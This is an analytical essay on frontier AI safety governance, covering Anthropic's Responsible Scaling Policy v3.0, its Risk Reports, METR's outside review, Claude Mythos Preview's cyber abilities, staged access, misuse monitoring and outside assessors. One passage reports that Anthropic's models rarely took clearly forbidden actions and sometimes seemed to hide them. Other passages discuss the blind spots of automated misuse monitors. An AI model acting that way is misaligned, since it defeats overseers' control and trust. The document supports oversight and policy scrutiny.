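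A year earlier, all the researchers Anthropic surveyed had agreed that Claude Opus 4 could not do an entry-level researcher's job. The company suspected that fewer people would have given high answers about Mythos Preview if it had discussed the question with them, as happened with the previous model. Such a discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it would bias the survey if managers held it only with people who gave alarming answers.

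The trend in test scores could not rule out a doubling, since most of the range was above 2. Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the acceleration. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that they had worked without much help from AI. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to show the public, because the research was secret.

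Anthropic's argument from productivity also depends on something no test had measured. Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power to try out their ideas, so the company estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly ten times more, to about 40 times, before progress doubled. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power *e*. Its estimate then implies

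*e* = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

A fourfold rise in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. But if *e* were 0.5, the same rise would double the pace of progress and cross the threshold, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the survey is accurate.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The decision depended mainly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its scaling policy. The company published examples of the model's failures to support the decision. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even though the user had twice asked it to check its facts.

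### From preset safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic had already changed its policy to rely less on fixed tests. Until February 2026, a model that crossed a threshold moved to a preset AI Safety Level, which specified the protections it needed. The company implied that it would pause development if it could not provide them.

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pause and the higher preset levels. It kept the existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also introduced the periodic Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes a case for how large each risk is, given what its models can do and how well its safeguards work. A separate roadmap sets out safety goals that the company does not treat as binding.

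Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe two reasons for the change. Anthropic believes that if it paused alone, less careful companies would overtake it and it would lose the chance to do useful safety research. It also thought the old levels discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have led to very expensive safeguards or a pause. Wagner made the same argument about chemical firms and toxicity tests.

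Ambiguous tests strengthened this incentive. Two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". When a company has to rely on judgement, the burden a conclusion would impose is more likely to influence whether the company reaches it. Safeguards for Claude Opus 4 were affordable, but the next security level would have required protection against theft by governments. Anthropic now recommends that level for the whole industry and does not promise to reach it alone.

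Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a company would face a public outcry if it broke a promise to pause, but might not if it admitted to a high risk in a long report.

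Defenders of the new policy reply that Anthropic's promise was never unconditional, since a footnote in the old policy let the company weaken its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow, and they came to view the change more favourably after studying it. These arguments are a good defence of the new policy, but they don't fully answer the complaint about the old one, because many people had thought the promise was firm and Anthropic had not corrected them.

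An argued case also gives a developer more room to interpret its own thresholds. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons, simply by making them more productive. It decided the model had not crossed the threshold, because by "significant help" it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert. Its own tests supported this distinction, since experts found the model good at combining published research but poor at judging which new ideas would work. The company revised the threshold in May, and the new wording may describe the danger better, but a drug company that changed its main measure of success after seeing the trial results would rightly face suspicion.

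### The case for "very low" risk from automated research

The section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how an argued case works. It begins with the danger that AI doing research by itself might speed up a technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or might help produce AI systems that pursue dangerous goals.

Anthropic then judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could do long programming tasks to a high standard but was far from automating all the work that research involves. Its safeguards were continued checks on the model's research ability and on whether it had dangerous goals. The company concluded that the risk was "very low".

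Anthropic rated the other three risks in the report higher. It described the risks from sabotage and known weapons as very low "but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons as low but substantially uncertain. It therefore gave its lowest rating to an area where it was already looking for new methods as models became too capable for the old ones.

METR reviewed this part of the report with access to some material that Anthropic had not published. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but it could do no more than publish this disagreement. The risk may still have been low, since a poorly argued conclusion can be correct. But under the rule that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, a failure to show that the risk was low was enough to require stronger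 protections.

The review put some pressure on the company. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report and said it would publish another review if the revisions materially affected its opinions. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a model is extremely capable and its report is heavily redacted, so it did not require this one. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern it, the power to request such reviews.

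METR published the review on 8 May, a month after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. By then the model it covered was no longer the company's most capable. Anthropic had updated its argument to cover the new model, but readers of that update did not yet have METR's objections to the original.

### Looking for dangers nobody has listed

A Risk Report can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. One way to find others is to let experts explore a model freely, but none of the twelve developers had committed to this in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

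Outside experts helped OpenAI prepare for the launch of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's threshold concerned novices who want to make a known biological weapon. While working with OpenAI on its threat model, the experts pointed out that the agent might also help trained scientists make and modify such weapons. OpenAI added safeguards against this risk before the launch, although its threshold did not cover it.

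Testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also noticed that the agent's skill at finding and combining many sources let it do things that earlier models could not. It was no better than o3 on tasks that did not need this skill, so testers using a fixed set of questions could easily have missed the change.

Experts are likely to find dangers in fields they know. They also have little time. SecureBio's two virologists, for example, spent about ten hours probing the agent by hand. Even with much more time, they would not have found a problem that appears only when thousands of copies operate at once, like the run on insulin in the pharmacy example.

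A developer's staff may learn more about a model by using it in their own work, but this exposes the company to the model before anyone understands it. Anthropic reviewed the behaviour of an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, to check that it would not damage the company's systems. This was its first such review. A one-day review can catch common problems, but Anthropic later found that its models had, in rare cases, taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, had seemed to hide them.

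### Claude Mythos Preview

Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, the day the new policy took effect. The old policy had listed cyber operations as a capability to assess but set no formal threshold for them, and the new one removed the references to them. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic still tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills. The model solved all 35 challenges in one standard test on every attempt, so the test could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic learned more by trying the model on real software, where the model found previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and often worked out how to exploit them. Outside testers, who were free to choose what to examine, reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on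 a company's network that would take an expert more than ten hours.

Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public but offered access to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. It monitored their use for signs of attacks but did not automatically block requests that looked like hacking, because defenders need to find and test the same flaws that attackers exploit.

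The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision, as Anthropic pointed out. The company had found a dangerous ability that its thresholds did not cover, and it responded with a stricter limit than it had applied to Claude Opus 4, whose abilities they did cover. But without a threshold, the public could not predict when the company would widen access.

### Staged access and monitoring

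According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company widened access in stages. It added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, then released more capable versions to small groups of vetted users. US export controls interrupted access to one of these versions, Mythos 5, until the government approved its return to a set of American organisations. By November 2026, security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes. Everyone else could use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit what it does in risky areas.

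Staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have similar tools, and gives the developer time to discover unexpected abilities. But restricting the number of users does not limit the damage each could do to others, and a vetted organisation may still have untrustworthy employees. Once a model reaches the public, its filters protect only against the kinds of misuse they were designed to catch, so anyone can use a dangerous ability that nobody noticed during the restricted stage.

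Monitoring after release may still reveal a dangerous ability, since millions of users will try things that testers did not. OpenAI expected that someone making a biological weapon would need its agent's help for weeks or months, which would leave time to detect and ban them. That argument is less reassuring for a cyberattack, which an AI agent might finish in hours.

Automated monitors also have to be designed to detect specific kinds of misuse. Those for Mythos Preview looked for hacking and for work on chemical or biological weapons, so they were unlikely to detect a different kind of danger. A developer needs records of past use to investigate such a danger. Anthropic normally keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days, but some customers in its cybersecurity programme can keep an existing arrangement under which it stores none of their data. These customers are among the few users with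 access to the model's full hacking abilities.

### Outside assessors

Outside assessors can check a developer's judgement, but how much they can check depends on when they arrive and what they see. An assessor who reads a finished report can test its argument. An embedded assessor, who works inside the company while staff train and use a model, can also see how staff ran the tests, ask about results left out of the report, and hear about a surprising ability before anyone has written a threshold for it.

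METR's reviews provided some outside scrutiny of Anthropic's risk reports. METR received an unredacted version of the company's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February, and a revised version on 3 March (METR, 2026). For its later report on sabotage risks from Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked reviewers to comment on whether its redactions were appropriate. Such comments help to show whether a company is using secrecy to hide weak evidence.

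Even an embedded assessor sees only what the developer allows, and cannot report a danger that neither they nor the staff have noticed. Assessors who work closely with a company for months may also become less willing to criticise it, especially if the company can end their access. They also cannot always publish what persuaded them. For example, Anthropic gave outside reviewers extra details about the human research behind Mythos Preview's gains, but those details are secret, so everyone else has to rely on the reviewers' competence and independence.
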